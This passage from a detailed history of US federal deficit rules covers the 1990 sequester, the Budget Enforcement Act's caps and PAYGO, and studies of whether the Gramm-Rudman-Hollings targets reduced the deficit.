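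The October 1989 order rested on economic assumptions from July, and the act required no second test as the forecasts got worse. The same thing had happened in fiscal 1989. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Economic Outlook and Projections* (1989) raised the deficit estimate for that year to $155 billion in January 1989, with more than eight months of the fiscal year left. In April 1990 Mitchell cited an official estimate of $123.8 billion for fiscal 1990, which was $13.8 billion above the trigger but required no cut.

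GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) again found that OMB and the President had substantially complied with the act, but it also criticized the act for encouraging short-term solutions. GAO reached both conclusions in November 1989, more than ten months before anyone could know that year's deficit.

Mitchell proposed a second, midyear sequester, mainly to stop Congress from adding spending after the October test. In the spring of 1990 it would have required about $24 billion of cuts, with only half a year left to make them. But the deficit forecast it relied on would still have been nearly $97 billion too low.

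Congress could instead have required later budgets to make up for any excess. That would have closed the gap between forecast and result, but it would have been impossible to enforce after a year like fiscal 1990, when the deficit was $120.4 billion above the target. The fiscal 1991 target was $64 billion, so subtracting the whole excess would have required a surplus of about $56 billion.

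## Fiscal 1991 and the Budget Enforcement Act: the targets are given up

The deficit target for fiscal 1991 was $64 billion. In October 1990 OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion, which required about $83 billion of automatic cuts, five times as much as the year before. President Bush ordered the cuts on 15 October, and three weeks later he signed the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which canceled them. The act limited the spending and tax bills Congress could pass and let the deficit targets change with the economy.

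### An $83 billion gap

The Congressional Research Service reports that OMB's forecast required cuts of $41.7 billion in defense spending and the same amount in nondefense spending. Defense programs subject to the cuts would each have lost 34.7 percent, and nondefense programs 31.6 percent.

A year earlier the forecast had been only $16.1 billion over the target. The excess then grew by about $67 billion. More than half of that growth, $36 billion, came from the schedule Congress wrote in 1987, which lowered the target from $100 billion to $64 billion. The rest came from OMB's higher forecast.

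In January 1990 the Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of $138 billion in both fiscal 1990 and fiscal 1991, and it expected little further progress unless policies changed. That forecast was $74 billion above the 1991 target, and it soon proved far too low. Congress's 1987 schedule had postponed the large reductions until after the 1988 election, and some of the savings since then had come from loan prepayments, shifted payment dates and accounting changes that did not reduce the 1991 deficit.

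New laws had almost no effect on the gap between the deficit and the target. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) estimated the deficit at $163.4 billion under the laws in force on 5 October, which was $99.4 billion over the target and the same as under the laws in force on 1 January. Congress had added some emergency spending, and CBO expected Iraq to default on $1.1 billion of federally guaranteed loans because of American sanctions, but other measures had offset these costs.

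The economy was also weakening. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August pushed up oil prices. In July the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had expected growth of 2.5 percent in 1991, but by October it expected only 0.6 percent, according to its *The 1990 Budget Agreement* (1990). It estimated that the change in the economic outlook added $41 billion to the fiscal 1991 deficit. None of this appeared in CBO's October sequester report, which still used economic assumptions from June.

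The sequester forecasts also left out most of the coming cost of the savings and loan rescue, since Congress had not yet provided the money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) warned that including it would push the deficit over $230 billion. Here are the main forecasts for fiscal 1991:

| Forecast | Basis | Deficit ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
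| CBO, January 1990 | Ordinary forecast | 138 |
| CBO, July 1990 | Ordinary forecast | 232 |
| CBO, August 1990 | The act's rules | 165.2 |
| CBO, October 1990 | The act's rules | 163.4 |
| OMB, October 1990 | The act's rules | 147.3 |
| CBO, December 1990 | Ordinary forecast, after the budget deal | 253 |

The actual deficit was $269 billion. OMB's number, which determined the size of the cut, was the lowest forecast made after January.

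### A cut too large to carry out

Only about 19 percent of federal spending was open to uniform cuts. CBO's August report lists $121.2 billion of these outlays for defense and $121.3 billion for nondefense programs, out of a budget of $1,288.4 billion. If the forecast had included the savings and loan costs, the excess would have been at least $166 billion. On CBO's figures, eliminating it would have required cutting the eligible defense programs by about 68 percent and the eligible nondefense programs by about 63 percent.

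Even without the rescue, the cuts CBO calculated were severe. Under its October list of cuts by account, CBO would have lost $7.6 million of its own $20.5 million budget and OMB $17.5 million of its $47.0 million, more than a third for each of the two offices that calculated the sequester.

Bush had also exempted military personnel, which removed $77 billion from the defense spending subject to cuts. Without the exemption, CBO's August estimate of the defense cut would have been 25 percent instead of 41.8 percent. But American troops were arriving in Saudi Arabia for Operation Desert Shield, the military response to the invasion of Kuwait. Bush could hardly cut their pay, and cutting other defense spending by a third was not much more plausible.

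The threat of a sequester could force a deal only if each side thought the other might let it happen. The $23 billion sequester of 1987 was a credible threat, but by 1990 everyone could see that Congress and the President would stop an $83 billion one.

The prospect of the cuts still mattered, because they would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop them. It gave the negotiators a deadline, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as "faced with this looming sequester" when they made their deal. But it also gave them a reason to change the rules along with the budget, because the existing schedule would have lowered the target to $28 billion a year later.

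### The budget summit

Talks between the administration and congressional leaders began in May 1990. Bush had promised in his 1988 campaign not to raise taxes, but in June he accepted that a deal would have to include more revenue. In September the negotiators met at Andrews Air Force Base but left without a deal. A smaller group of congressional leaders and administration officials then finished the agreement at the Capitol and announced it on 30 September, the last day of fiscal 1990. They promised to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years.

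The House rejected the plan on 5 October. Many Republicans objected to the taxes, and many Democrats objected to higher fuel taxes and Medicare cuts. Bush then vetoed a stopgap spending bill, and parts of the government closed over the holiday weekend. The House approved a revised budget resolution on 8 October, and the Senate followed the next day. The resolution required committees to find $246 billion from taxes and direct spending, and it set totals for appropriations.

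Bush issued the *Final Order for Emergency Deficit Control Measures for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) on 15 October, while Congress was still writing the bills. Congress finished the reconciliation act on the weekend of 27–28 October, with a House vote of 228 to 200, and Bush signed it on 5 November. The law included the Budget Enforcement Act and rescinded the October order.

In December the Congressional Budget Office estimated the savings for fiscal 1991 to 1995, compared with its July forecast:

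| Source of savings | Five-year total ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Higher revenue | 158 |
| Entitlements and other direct spending | 80 |
| Appropriations already passed | 48 |
| Future appropriations held to the new limits | 149 |
| Lower interest costs | 60 |
| **Total** | **496** |

The tax changes included a 31 percent income tax bracket and an extra five cents a gallon on gasoline. Medicare accounted for $43 billion of the direct-spending savings, mostly through lower payments to doctors and hospitals. The appropriations that Congress had already passed cut defense by $91 billion over five years but raised nondefense spending by $43 billion.

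Unlike the 1985 act, this package included savings, and two-thirds of them became law when Bush signed it. The other third, about $164 billion including interest, depended on later Congresses staying within the appropriations limits.

### The case for letting the cuts happen

Some conservatives thought Congress should have let the old law work. Mitchell had defended the sequester in April 1990. A year later he and Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican National Committee analyst, attacked the deal in a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. They pointed out that Congress had raised taxes in budget deals in 1982, 1984, 1987 and 1989, and the deficit had risen the next year each time. But it rose by only $5 billion after the 1987 deal, and a weak economy explains part of the increases after 1982 and 1989.

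The sequester would also have saved more at first. CBO calculated that the deal reduced the fiscal 1991 deficit by $35 billion, less than half of what OMB's order was meant to save. Precedent was another good argument for the sequester. Congress had replaced one sequester in 1987 and most of another in 1989. If it now escaped the largest one by rewriting the law, there would be little reason to fear the next one.

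But the deficit would still have been far above the target. CBO's late-1990 figures imply a fiscal 1991 deficit of about $288 billion without the deal, or about $205 billion after subtracting the full $83 billion. The $83 billion cut equaled about 1.5 percent of GNP and would have come during a recession. It also covered only one year's funding, so Congress would have had to find the savings again for fiscal 1992. The deal's tax and benefit changes continued beyond the first year, and CBO expected the whole package to save $163 billion a year by 1995 if Congress kept within the limits.

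Mitchell and Quinlan's main evidence was CBO's five-year forecast. In July 1990 CBO expected deficits totaling $949 billion over 1991–95. In January 1991, with the deal in place, it expected $1,158 billion. They called the deal a failure because the total had gone up by $209 billion.

In their own column, changes in the economic outlook had added $325 billion to the forecast and technical changes $215 billion. So without the deal, the total would have been about $1,489 billion, or $331 billion higher. CBO had estimated the savings already enacted at the same $331 billion.

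They also blamed the recession partly on the new taxes. This is hard to accept because the recession began in July 1990 and Bush didn't sign the taxes until November. Mitchell and Quinlan argue that investors were already expecting the taxes. Those expectations may have had some effect, but CBO's explanation, which includes the jump in oil prices, doesn't depend on them.

### Separate sequesters

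People sometimes say that the 1990 act abolished sequestration. It actually created three kinds of sequester where there had been one. Congress' *Budget Enforcement Act of 1990* (1990) lists them in the order in which they applied:

- If appropriations exceeded a spending limit, the President had to cut discretionary programs.
- If new tax and direct-spending laws increased the deficit, he had to cut direct spending.
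- If the deficit still exceeded its target, he had to make further cuts under a procedure based on the old one.

Congress could not use savings under one of the first two rules to make up for a violation of the other. For instance, it could not pay for a tax cut by cutting a weapons program.

### Caps on appropriations

For fiscal 1991 to 1993, the act set separate caps for defense, international and domestic discretionary spending. For 1994 and 1995, it set one cap for all three. Each cap limited both budget authority and outlays.

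If Congress exceeded a category's cap, the President had to cut every nonexempt program in that category by the same percentage, with a 2 percent limit for certain health programs. The cuts did not affect other categories. Committees that wrote an excessive appropriation now put their own category at risk, whereas under the old law, overspending on farm subsidies could have led to cuts in the Navy's budget.

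The act also covered spending bills passed after 15 October, which the old law had ignored. If a bill passed before July pushed a category over its cap, a sequester followed 15 days later. If it passed in July or later, the next year's cap fell by the excess.

The caps rose if inflation was higher than the act had assumed, and also to make room for several listed items, including extra money for tax collection and forgiveness of Egypt's military debt. The largest exception was for emergencies. If both the President and Congress called an appropriation an emergency, the cap rose to cover it, with no limit on the amount. The act itself treated the extra cost of Desert Shield this way.

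The first test came four days after the signing. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Sequester Report Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) compared the year's appropriations with the adjusted caps on budget authority:

| Category | Cap ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) | Over or under the cap ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | 289,918 | 288,874 | −1,044 |
| International | 20,100 | 20,495 | +395 |
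| Domestic | 182,891 | 182,381 | −510 |
| Total | 492,909 | 491,750 | −1,159 |

Total appropriations were more than $1.1 billion under the combined limit, but a drafting error in a foreign aid bill put the international category $395 million over its own limit. On 9 November, Bush ordered a 1.9 percent cut to the international programs anyway, because the act made no exception for mistakes.

In its December paper, CBO took this as proof that the new procedures were effective. It shows that the procedures worked, but the test was easy because they cut money that Congress had never meant to provide. OMB expected Congress to fix the error the next year and planned to soften the effect until then. Congress rescinded the order in April 1991.

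Later that month, Bush's *Final Sequester Order* (1991) made a second cut, this time to domestic programs. GAO's *Budget Issues*, a review of how the act had worked that year, concluded that OMB had wrongly found domestic spending over its cap and that the cut was unnecessary. OMB's estimates still decided whether a sequester took place, so an error by one office could trigger a cut.

Errors were now likely to be smaller, though. The Congressional Budget Office's *Revised Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) found the same $395 million excess as OMB. The two offices' counts of defense budget authority differed by only $4 million out of $289 billion, while their deficit forecasts a year earlier had differed by $25.2 billion. Budget authority is mostly written in the bills themselves, so the offices had little to forecast.

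Outlays were harder to estimate than budget authority because they depend on how fast agencies spend. OMB expected fiscal 1991 outlays to be $2.5 billion higher than CBO did. The act therefore let outlays exceed the caps by small amounts, up to $2.5 billion for defense, as long as budget authority stayed within its limit. This allowance covered excess outlays of $703 million in the international category and $1.58 billion in the domestic category.

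### PAYGO

Congress does not set most direct spending or tax revenue each year, so a cap on annual appropriations could not limit them. Congress therefore created PAYGO, short for "pay as you go", which required that new tax and direct-spending laws, taken together, not increase the deficit. The rule applied to fiscal 1992 through 1995.

OMB kept a running scorecard of each new law's estimated effect. At the end of a session it added up the effects for the coming year, along with any balance left from earlier. A simplified example:

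| Entry on the scorecard | Effect on the deficit ($ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Balance from earlier laws | −1 |
| Tax cut | +5 |
| Higher farm payments | +2 |
| New user fee | −4 |
| **Net balance** | **+2** |

Congress would have to find another $2 billion, or the President would cut direct spending by that amount. Individual bills could add to the deficit as long as others offset the increase, and emergency laws did not count.

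Growth in existing programs did not count on the scorecard either. If Medicare costs rose by $10 billion because more people turned 65 and hospitals charged more, Congress did not have to offset the increase, because it had passed no new law. If Congress added a $1 billion benefit to Medicare, it had to offset the $1 billion.

The new sequester shared some of the old one's problems. The Congressional Research Service notes that a tax cut could lead to spending cuts in programs that had not grown. Social Security benefits were exempt, and Medicare could be cut by at most 4 percent. The rule was easy to enforce against a small violation, but offsetting a very large one would have taken all the money that could be cut, which later made the rule hard to take seriously.

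### Deficit targets that moved

The deficit targets stayed in the law, with much higher numbers and new rules. The Congressional Budget Office gives the targets set by Public Law 101-508, the reconciliation act that contained the Budget Enforcement Act. They left out Social Security, which was running a surplus, so the table also shows roughly what they would have been with Social Security included, as under the old law:

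| Fiscal year | 1987 target ($ billion) | 1990 target, without Social Security ($ billion) | Projected Social Security surplus ($ billion) | 1990 target with Social Security ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 64 | 327 | 66 | 261 |
| 1992 | 28 | 317 | 74 | 243 |
| 1993 | 0 | 236 | 83 | 153 |
| 1994 | – | 102 | 98 | 4 |
| 1995 | – | 83 | 114 | −31 |

On the old measure, which included Social Security, the 1991 target was about four times the previous one. The last figure is negative because the new schedule would have produced a surplus in 1995 on that measure. So on paper, Congress had postponed a balanced budget by about two years.

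The larger change was that the deficit targets could be adjusted. In the budgets for fiscal 1992 and 1993, the President had to adjust them for changes in economic and technical assumptions. For 1994 and 1995 he could choose whether to do so, and the old test against a fixed target could return only if he chose not to. If he adjusted the targets, and Congress kept to the caps and PAYGO, the deficit could not trigger a sequester.

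In December 1990, a month after Bush signed the act, CBO projected a fiscal 1992 deficit of $337 billion, not counting Social Security or the Postal Service. That was already $20 billion above the new target, and the gap for 1995 was $60 billion. A $20 billion gap would have triggered a sequester under the old law, but under the new one it led to a higher target.

Mitchell and Quinlan called this a loophole and warned that it would encourage officials to manipulate their assumptions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement* also argued that deficits would be higher than if policymakers had complied with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. That comparison assumes compliance with targets that Congress had missed every year.

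The warning about manipulation is also doubtful. Under fixed targets, an optimistic forecast could save a President from making billions of dollars of cuts. The 1990 deal also relied on optimistic forecasts. The administration assumed 4.2 percent growth in 1993, while CBO assumed 3.0 percent and private forecasters 2.7 percent. This made the deal's future deficits look smaller, but it did not let Congress appropriate more money under the caps.

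The critics were right that nothing in the new law forced the deficit down if the forecasts were wrong. *Budget Reconciliation*, a GAO review for two senior House Republicans, reports that in December 1990 CBO forecast a deficit of $170 billion for fiscal 1993, and that the actual deficit was $255 billion. The 1987 law would have required a balanced budget that year.

### One recession under two laws

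Suppose that the forecast deficit for fiscal 1992 exactly equals the target, and then a recession adds $55 billion. That is how much CBO's October 1990 economic assumptions added to its forecast for that year. Congress has kept its appropriations within the caps and passed no new tax or benefit laws. The cuts in this table use the amounts that CBO listed as open to them in August 1990:

| | 1987 law | 1990 law |
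| --- | --- | --- |
| Original target | $28 billion | $317 billion |
| Forecast deficit after the recession | $83 billion | $372 billion |
| Target after the recession | $28 billion | $372 billion |
| Excess over the target | $55 billion | 0 |
| Required sequester | $55 billion | 0 |
| Uniform cut to defense | 23 percent | 0 |
| Uniform cut to nondefense | 20 percent | 0 |

Under the 1987 law, the government has to cut spending because tax receipts have fallen and more people are out of work. The cuts weaken demand, which lowers receipts further. The 1990 law has the government borrow the $55 billion instead.

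If Congress also passes $6 billion of extra unemployment benefits without paying for them, the sequester under the old law grows to $61 billion. Under the 1990 law, the benefits count on the PAYGO scorecard and require a $6 billion sequester, unless Congress and the President call them an emergency. The 1990 law requires no sequester for the other $55 billion, because Congress did not choose it.

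If the economy weakened after the President sent his budget to Congress, the adjusted target stayed the same. But the act also required OMB to keep using the budget's economic assumptions until the next budget, so the weaker economy could not cause a sequester either.

Both laws also let Congress suspend the rules when growth was low. Under the old law this was the only protection against a case like the one in the table, and it depended on spotting the recession in time. In August 1990 CBO reported growth of 1.7 and 1.2 percent in the two most recent quarters, just above the 1 percent limit, and neither CBO nor most other economists expected the economy to shrink. Economists later dated the start of the recession to July 1990.

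The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets limited an outcome, the deficit, which depended on the economy, bank failures and old laws as well as on Congress. The Budget Enforcement Act's caps and PAYGO rule limited Congress's decisions instead, so Congress could know whether it had complied when it voted, and it was clear who was responsible for a violation. But the deficit could rise even if Congress complied perfectly. Health costs, for example, could grow every year under existing law without any committee breaking a rule.

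Robert Reischauer, the director of CBO, told Congress in 1993 that budget procedures are much better at enforcing agreements to cut the deficit than at forcing politicians to reach them. The events of 1990 mostly support him, though the threat of a sequester helped bring about the agreement that the new rules then enforced.

### The rules after 1990

Congress extended the caps and PAYGO twice. In August 1993, as part of another deficit-reduction law, it extended both through fiscal 1998. In August 1997 it set new caps through 2002 and applied PAYGO to laws passed through that year. It also reset the PAYGO balances to zero and kept the savings from the 1997 budget deal off the scorecard, so that later Congresses could not spend them.

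The government ran surpluses from fiscal 1998 to 2001, and Congress became less willing to stay within the limits. The emergency exemption was the easiest way around the caps. For fiscal 2000, Congress used it to exempt $4.5 billion for the 2000 census, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

The caps expired in 2002. By then the PAYGO scorecard included the cost of a large 2001 tax cut, and a sequester was due for fiscal 2003. On 2 December 2002 President George W. Bush signed a law that set the scorecard balances to zero, which prevented that sequester and any later one under the 1990 rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill had wide support in both chambers.

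Congress brought PAYGO back in February 2010, and in August 2011 it set new caps on discretionary spending for fiscal 2012 to 2021. The 2011 law also required further cuts if a special committee could not agree on more savings. The committee reached no agreement, and some of the cuts took effect in 2013. Congress then raised the reduced caps in four deals, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, which together covered every fiscal year from 2014 to 2021.

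No sequester has occurred under the 2010 version of PAYGO, because Congress has repeatedly excluded costly laws from the scorecard, postponed their effects or cleared the balances. The largest recent case was the tax and spending law of 4 July 2025. CBO estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, far more than a sequester could recover from the programs it is allowed to cut. Congress blocked the resulting cuts, due in early 2026, through the November 2025 law that ended that autumn's government shutdown.

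## Did the targets reduce the deficit?

The federal deficit exceeded its target in every fiscal year from 1986 to 1991. In this table, the official estimate is the forecast that the sequester procedure used that year, and all amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Official estimate | Sequester ordered | Sequester kept | Actual deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
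| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 220.5 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 173 | 0 | 0 | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | – | 23 | 0 | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | 0 | 0 | 152.0 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 220.4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 147.3 | 83.3 | 0 | 268.7 |

The 1987 estimate comes from CBO and could not trigger a cut without a vote. The 1988 row has no estimate because that year's cut was a fixed amount. The actual deficits come from Poterba and colleagues, except for 1991, which follows from OMB figures that Mitchell gives in *Washington's Budget Binge* (1992).

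The 1985 targets allowed deficits totaling $532 billion over the six years, but actual deficits totaled $1,167 billion. The sequesters that Congress kept came to $17.4 billion, or 1.5 percent of the actual deficits. So if the law reduced the deficit by much, it did so mainly through the threat of cuts.

Whether the law worked depends on what the deficits would have been without it, so the missed targets don't settle the question. In fiscal 1989 the deficit was $16 billion above the target. The law achieved a great deal if that deficit would otherwise have been $250 billion, but almost nothing if it would have been $155 billion. Coming close to a target doesn't prove much either, since the nearest miss was in fiscal 1987, when the law had no working trigger.

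### CBO's two projections from August 1985

Miller used a pair of projections that CBO made four months before Reagan signed the act. One assumed that existing policies would continue. The other assumed that Congress would carry out its new budget plan for fiscal 1986–88 and keep the same policies through 1990. Here they are beside the actual deficits, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Without the plan | With the plan | Actual deficit |
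| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 212 | 175 | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 229 | 163 | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 243 | 143 | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 264 | 132 | 152.0 |
| 1990 | 285 | 120 | 220.4 |

Miller wrote in early 1989, so he had results only for 1986 through 1988. Actual deficits in those years averaged $15 billion above the path with the plan. He checked whether an unexpectedly strong economy had kept them that low. Growth averaged 3.2 percent and short-term interest rates averaged 6.2 percent, while CBO had assumed 3.4 percent and 7.3 percent. By CBO's rules of thumb, these differences made its projections at most $8 billion too high in any year. Miller concluded that Congress had roughly followed the plan and that the law had made it do so.

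The $15 billion average makes the fit look closer than it was, because misses above and below the plan partly cancel out. The deficit was $46 billion above the plan in 1986, $13 billion below it in 1987 and $12 billion above it in 1988. Ignoring direction, the average miss was about $24 billion. Still, by 1988 the deficit was much closer to the path with the plan than to the path without it.

The comparison holds up for 1989, when the deficit was $112 billion below the path without the plan. In 1990 the deficit was only $65 billion below that path and $100 billion above the path with the plan. By January 1991 Miller sounded less confident. In *Playing By the Rules*, Chari and Miller (1991) wrote that the government was running "ever larger budget deficits" despite the law's discipline.

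Deciding how much of the gap to credit to the law is harder. Congress adopted the plan before the three senators offered their amendment. Miller credits the law because Congress seemed unable to act on the plan until the law forced it to. That is plausible, but Congress was also working on a separate savings bill, and some of those savings might have become law anyway.

The defense savings make the targets' effect on the deficit even more doubtful. Defense accounted for $74 billion of the $164 billion that CBO expected the plan to save in 1990. Lower interest costs accounted for $33 billion, other discretionary programs $26 billion, entitlements $20 billion and revenue $11 billion. But the military buildup was already unpopular. In five Gallup polls between 1982 and 1987, support for military cuts ranged from 57 to 66 percent. The House had voted for a smaller defense budget before anyone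 proposed the deficit targets. Defense spending would probably have slowed without them, though perhaps not by as much.

The Heritage Foundation's *What the States Can Teach Congress About Balancing the Budget* credits the law with lowering the 1989 deficit by about $100 billion. This estimate doesn't independently support Miller, because both use CBO's August 1985 report.

### A $59 billion estimate

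Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989*, modeled the law as a negotiation among the defenders of many programs, rather than a contest between the President and Congress. Because some programs were exempt from the law's automatic cuts, only the defenders of the others have a reason to accept a budget deal in this model.

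If this is right, the law should have held down spending on the exposed programs but not on the exempt ones. They found that spending on exposed programs was lower than it would otherwise have been, while spending on exempt programs, if anything, grew faster.

They estimate that the law had reduced outlays by $59 billion by fiscal 1989. If that is the saving in 1989 alone, which seems the more natural reading, that year's deficit would have been about $211 billion without the law, or about 4 percent of GNP instead of 2.9 percent. If it is the total since 1986, the average saving was only about $15 billion a year. Even a saving of $59 billion in 1989 alone is about half of Miller's $112 billion gap for that year. The two figures should differ somewhat, because Miller's gap includes taxes and every other reason the deficit was lower than CBO projected.

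Hahm and colleagues also found that the law restrained spending more effectively after the 1987 changes, which raised the targets but restored the automatic trigger for spending cuts. Looser targets with a working trigger apparently restrained spending more than tighter targets without one.

In a final exercise, they estimated that the law partly restored pre-Reagan spending priorities. This fits the military's share of GNP, which rose from 5.0 percent in 1980 to 6.5 percent in 1986 and then fell to 5.9 percent in 1989.

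Congress didn't choose the exemptions at random, which weakens the comparison between exempt and exposed programs. Social Security and interest on the debt might have outgrown the rest of the budget under any law. The $59 billion figure is therefore only as reliable as the model's estimate of how each program would have grown without the targets.

### Two questions about Social Security

Social Security's surplus counted toward the targets, and it grew from $17 billion in fiscal 1986 to $52 billion in fiscal 1989. The total deficit fell by $69 billion over the same years, so the $35 billion increase in the surplus accounts for about half of the improvement. Poterba and colleagues trace the larger surplus to increases in the payroll taxes that fund the program. Congress had scheduled those increases in 1983, two years before it passed the deficit targets.

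Miller responded to such claims by saying that the growing surplus had "no effect on the turnaround in the deficit picture". CBO already knew about the tax increases in August 1985 and had counted the growing surplus when it projected that the deficit would reach $285 billion in 1990.

Both claims can be true. The table assumes that CBO's 1985 projection of the Social Security surplus was exactly right, which was probably not quite the case:

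| | Fiscal 1986 ($ billion) | Fiscal 1989 ($ billion) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total deficit CBO projected without the plan | 212 | 264 | +52 |
| Social Security surplus | 17 | 52 | +35 |
| Projected deficit in the rest of the budget | 229 | 316 | +87 |
| Actual deficit in the rest of the budget | 238 | 205 | −33 |

Poterba's point explains part of the fall in the deficit from 1986 to 1989, which would have been $33 billion instead of $69 billion without Social Security. Miller's point is about why the 1989 deficit was lower than CBO had expected. CBO had already counted the Social Security surplus in its forecast, and it expected the rest of the budget to worsen by $87 billion. The rest of the budget improved by $33 billion instead, so the surplus can't explain the difference.

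Miller's question is more useful for judging the law because it concerns what would have happened without the plan. But his answer rules out only one rival explanation for the gap, Social Security, so it doesn't show that the law caused it. Poterba's figures are a good reason not to treat the whole $69 billion fall as new restraint by Congress.

### Savings that did not last

Reischauer, who was then running CBO, acknowledged in *Taxes and Spending Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings* (1990) that many people considered the law a failure, but he doubted that any other process could have achieved even its "modicum of success".

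He also estimated that half of the deficit reduction under the law came from one-time savings, such as selling assets and moving agencies off budget. Auerbach (1994), in *The U.S. Fiscal Problem*, cites this estimate and adds a test of his own. Each time CBO revised its forecasts, it recorded how much new policies had changed the deficit for the current year and the five after it. Auerbach compared the timing of these changes before, during and after the deficit targets:

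| Period | Average effect of new policies |
| --- | --- |
| Before the 1985 law | Raised the current year's deficit and lowered the next five |
| Under the deficit targets | Lowered the current year's deficit considerably, with little effect five years later |
| After the 1990 law | Raised the current year's deficit and saved more in later years |

The timing of savings is some of the best evidence that the targets changed what Congress did. The law tested only one year's deficit, and savings moved into that year while the law was in force. The pattern disappeared when Congress switched to rules that covered several years. Auerbach left out policy changes made at the same time as the 1985 and 1990 laws, so those two large packages don't account for the result.

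But moving savings forward does not permanently reduce the deficit. A normal tax reform, with no obvious gimmick, can affect the timing of revenue in the same way as an asset sale. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 ended a tax credit for companies that invested and partly made up for this by lowering the corporate tax rate. Ending the credit raised revenue immediately, while the lower rate gave some of it back over many years.

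Auerbach also showed with simple algebra how Congress could comply and still miss. If new policies bring the official forecast exactly down to the target, then:

**Actual deficit** = target + economic forecast error + technical forecast error

The $10 billion margin also contributed to the misses. In fiscal 1989, the deficit exceeded the target by $16 billion. OMB's forecast was $9.5 billion above the target, which the margin allowed, and the actual deficit was $6.5 billion above the forecast. In fiscal 1990, forecast error accounted for most of the miss.

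OMB's optimism was only part of the forecasting problem. Auerbach calculated that policies adopted after CBO's first forecasts reduced the deficits of fiscal 1988 to 1993 by an average of $154 billion a year. If those forecasts had otherwise been right, the government would have run surpluses in 1991 and 1992. Instead, the economy did worse than CBO expected, medical programs cost more, and taxes raised less even after allowing for the economy. The $154 billion includes the effects of other policies, among them the 1990 budget deal, so it does not measure what the deficit targets achieved. But it shows that a large deficit can follow several rounds of real savings.

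Auerbach nevertheless concluded that the budget rules of the previous decade had not achieved "sustained deficit reduction". That seems right for the deficit targets, since the lower deficits lasted only from 1987 to 1989.

### How a repealable rule might still matter

Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, explains how the targets could have changed what Congress did even though any Congress could repeal them by majority vote. Suppose every member wants a low deficit but also wants money for a favorite program. Without a limit, a member who holds back gives up the program and still gets a high deficit, because everyone else keeps spending. With a limit on the total, more money for one program means less for another, and the members' demands may cancel out. They could all prefer this result and still be unable to reach it without the rule.

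Auerbach looked for such effects in federal budgets from fiscal 1962 to 2006. He divided the years into periods with different budget rules and examined how spending responded to the previous year's budget balance and to the strength of the economy. If the rules made no difference, the responses should have stayed about the same from one period to the next. He concluded that the rules had some effects, but he called any conclusion about success at controlling the deficit "highly tentative".

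The caution makes sense because only about five annual budgets were subject to the deficit targets. The presidency, the parties in control of Congress, the defense budget and the economy also changed between periods. Nondefense discretionary spending did fall as a share of potential GDP under the targets, but it also fell under the next set of rules, so the decline doesn't show that deficit targets work better than spending caps.

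Poterba (1996), in *Do Budget Rules Work?*, reviewed evidence from the federal government, the states and other countries and concluded that budget rules affect fiscal results. He didn't think the evidence was precise enough to predict the effect of a particular change in the rules.

In *Do Balanced Budget Rules Work?*, Inman (1996) argued that an effective limit must apply to the final deficit rather than a forecast, have a constitutional basis, be enforced by an independent body with real penalties, and be hard to amend. The deficit targets after 1987 met none of these conditions. On this view, we should expect the law to have had a fairly small effect, even if better-designed rules have a large one.

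### The case that the law worked

Corrected for the business cycle, the deficit rose every year between 1981 and 1986, from 0.8 to 4.3 percent of GNP. It fell to 3.5 percent in 1987 and stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 percent through 1989. The law did not balance the budget, but the rise stopped soon after Congress passed it.

Spending growth slowed sharply too. Federal outlays grew by about 9.9 percent a year from fiscal 1980 to 1985 and by about 4.8 percent a year from 1985 to 1989. Lower inflation explains part of the slowdown, but outlays also fell as a share of GNP, from 23.7 percent in 1986 to 22.2 percent in 1989. Military spending accounted for 0.6 points of that 1.5-point decline, and spending other than the military, interest and payments to individuals accounted for another 0.6. Payments to individuals, most of which were exempt from a sequester or subject to only limited cuts, accounted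 for just 0.3 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the threat of a sequester was restraining the programs it could cut.

Budget agreements may also have come closer to their deficit goals under the law. According to the Tax Foundation (1990), a 1984 agreement aimed for a fiscal 1985 deficit of $181 billion, but the actual deficit was $212 billion, a miss of $31 billion. The 1987 agreement, made under the threat of a sequester, missed its fiscal 1989 goal by $11 billion. Two agreements are weak evidence, especially since the economy was strong in 1988.

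Defenders can also explain the bad result in 1990, when much of the new spending went to the savings and loan rescue. In July 1990 CBO expected a deficit of $195 billion, including $36 billion for the rescue. Without the rescue, the expected deficit was $159 billion, compared with $143 billion on the same basis in 1989. Congress had not suddenly abandoned restraint, though the actual deficit was $25 billion higher than CBO expected.

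In 1992, Mitchell calculated that domestic spending, after inflation, grew by 1.09 percent a year under the deficit targets and by 8.38 percent a year under the 1990 rules. But the second period included a recession, when spending on unemployment benefits and other aid rises automatically, so his comparison mixes the effect of the rules with the effect of the economy.

### The case that it failed

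The deficit was $220.4 billion in fiscal 1990, when the target was $100 billion. It was less than $1 billion lower than in fiscal 1986, though it had fallen from 5.3 percent of GNP to 4.1 percent. GAO wrote in 1990 that "at present the deficit is out of control".

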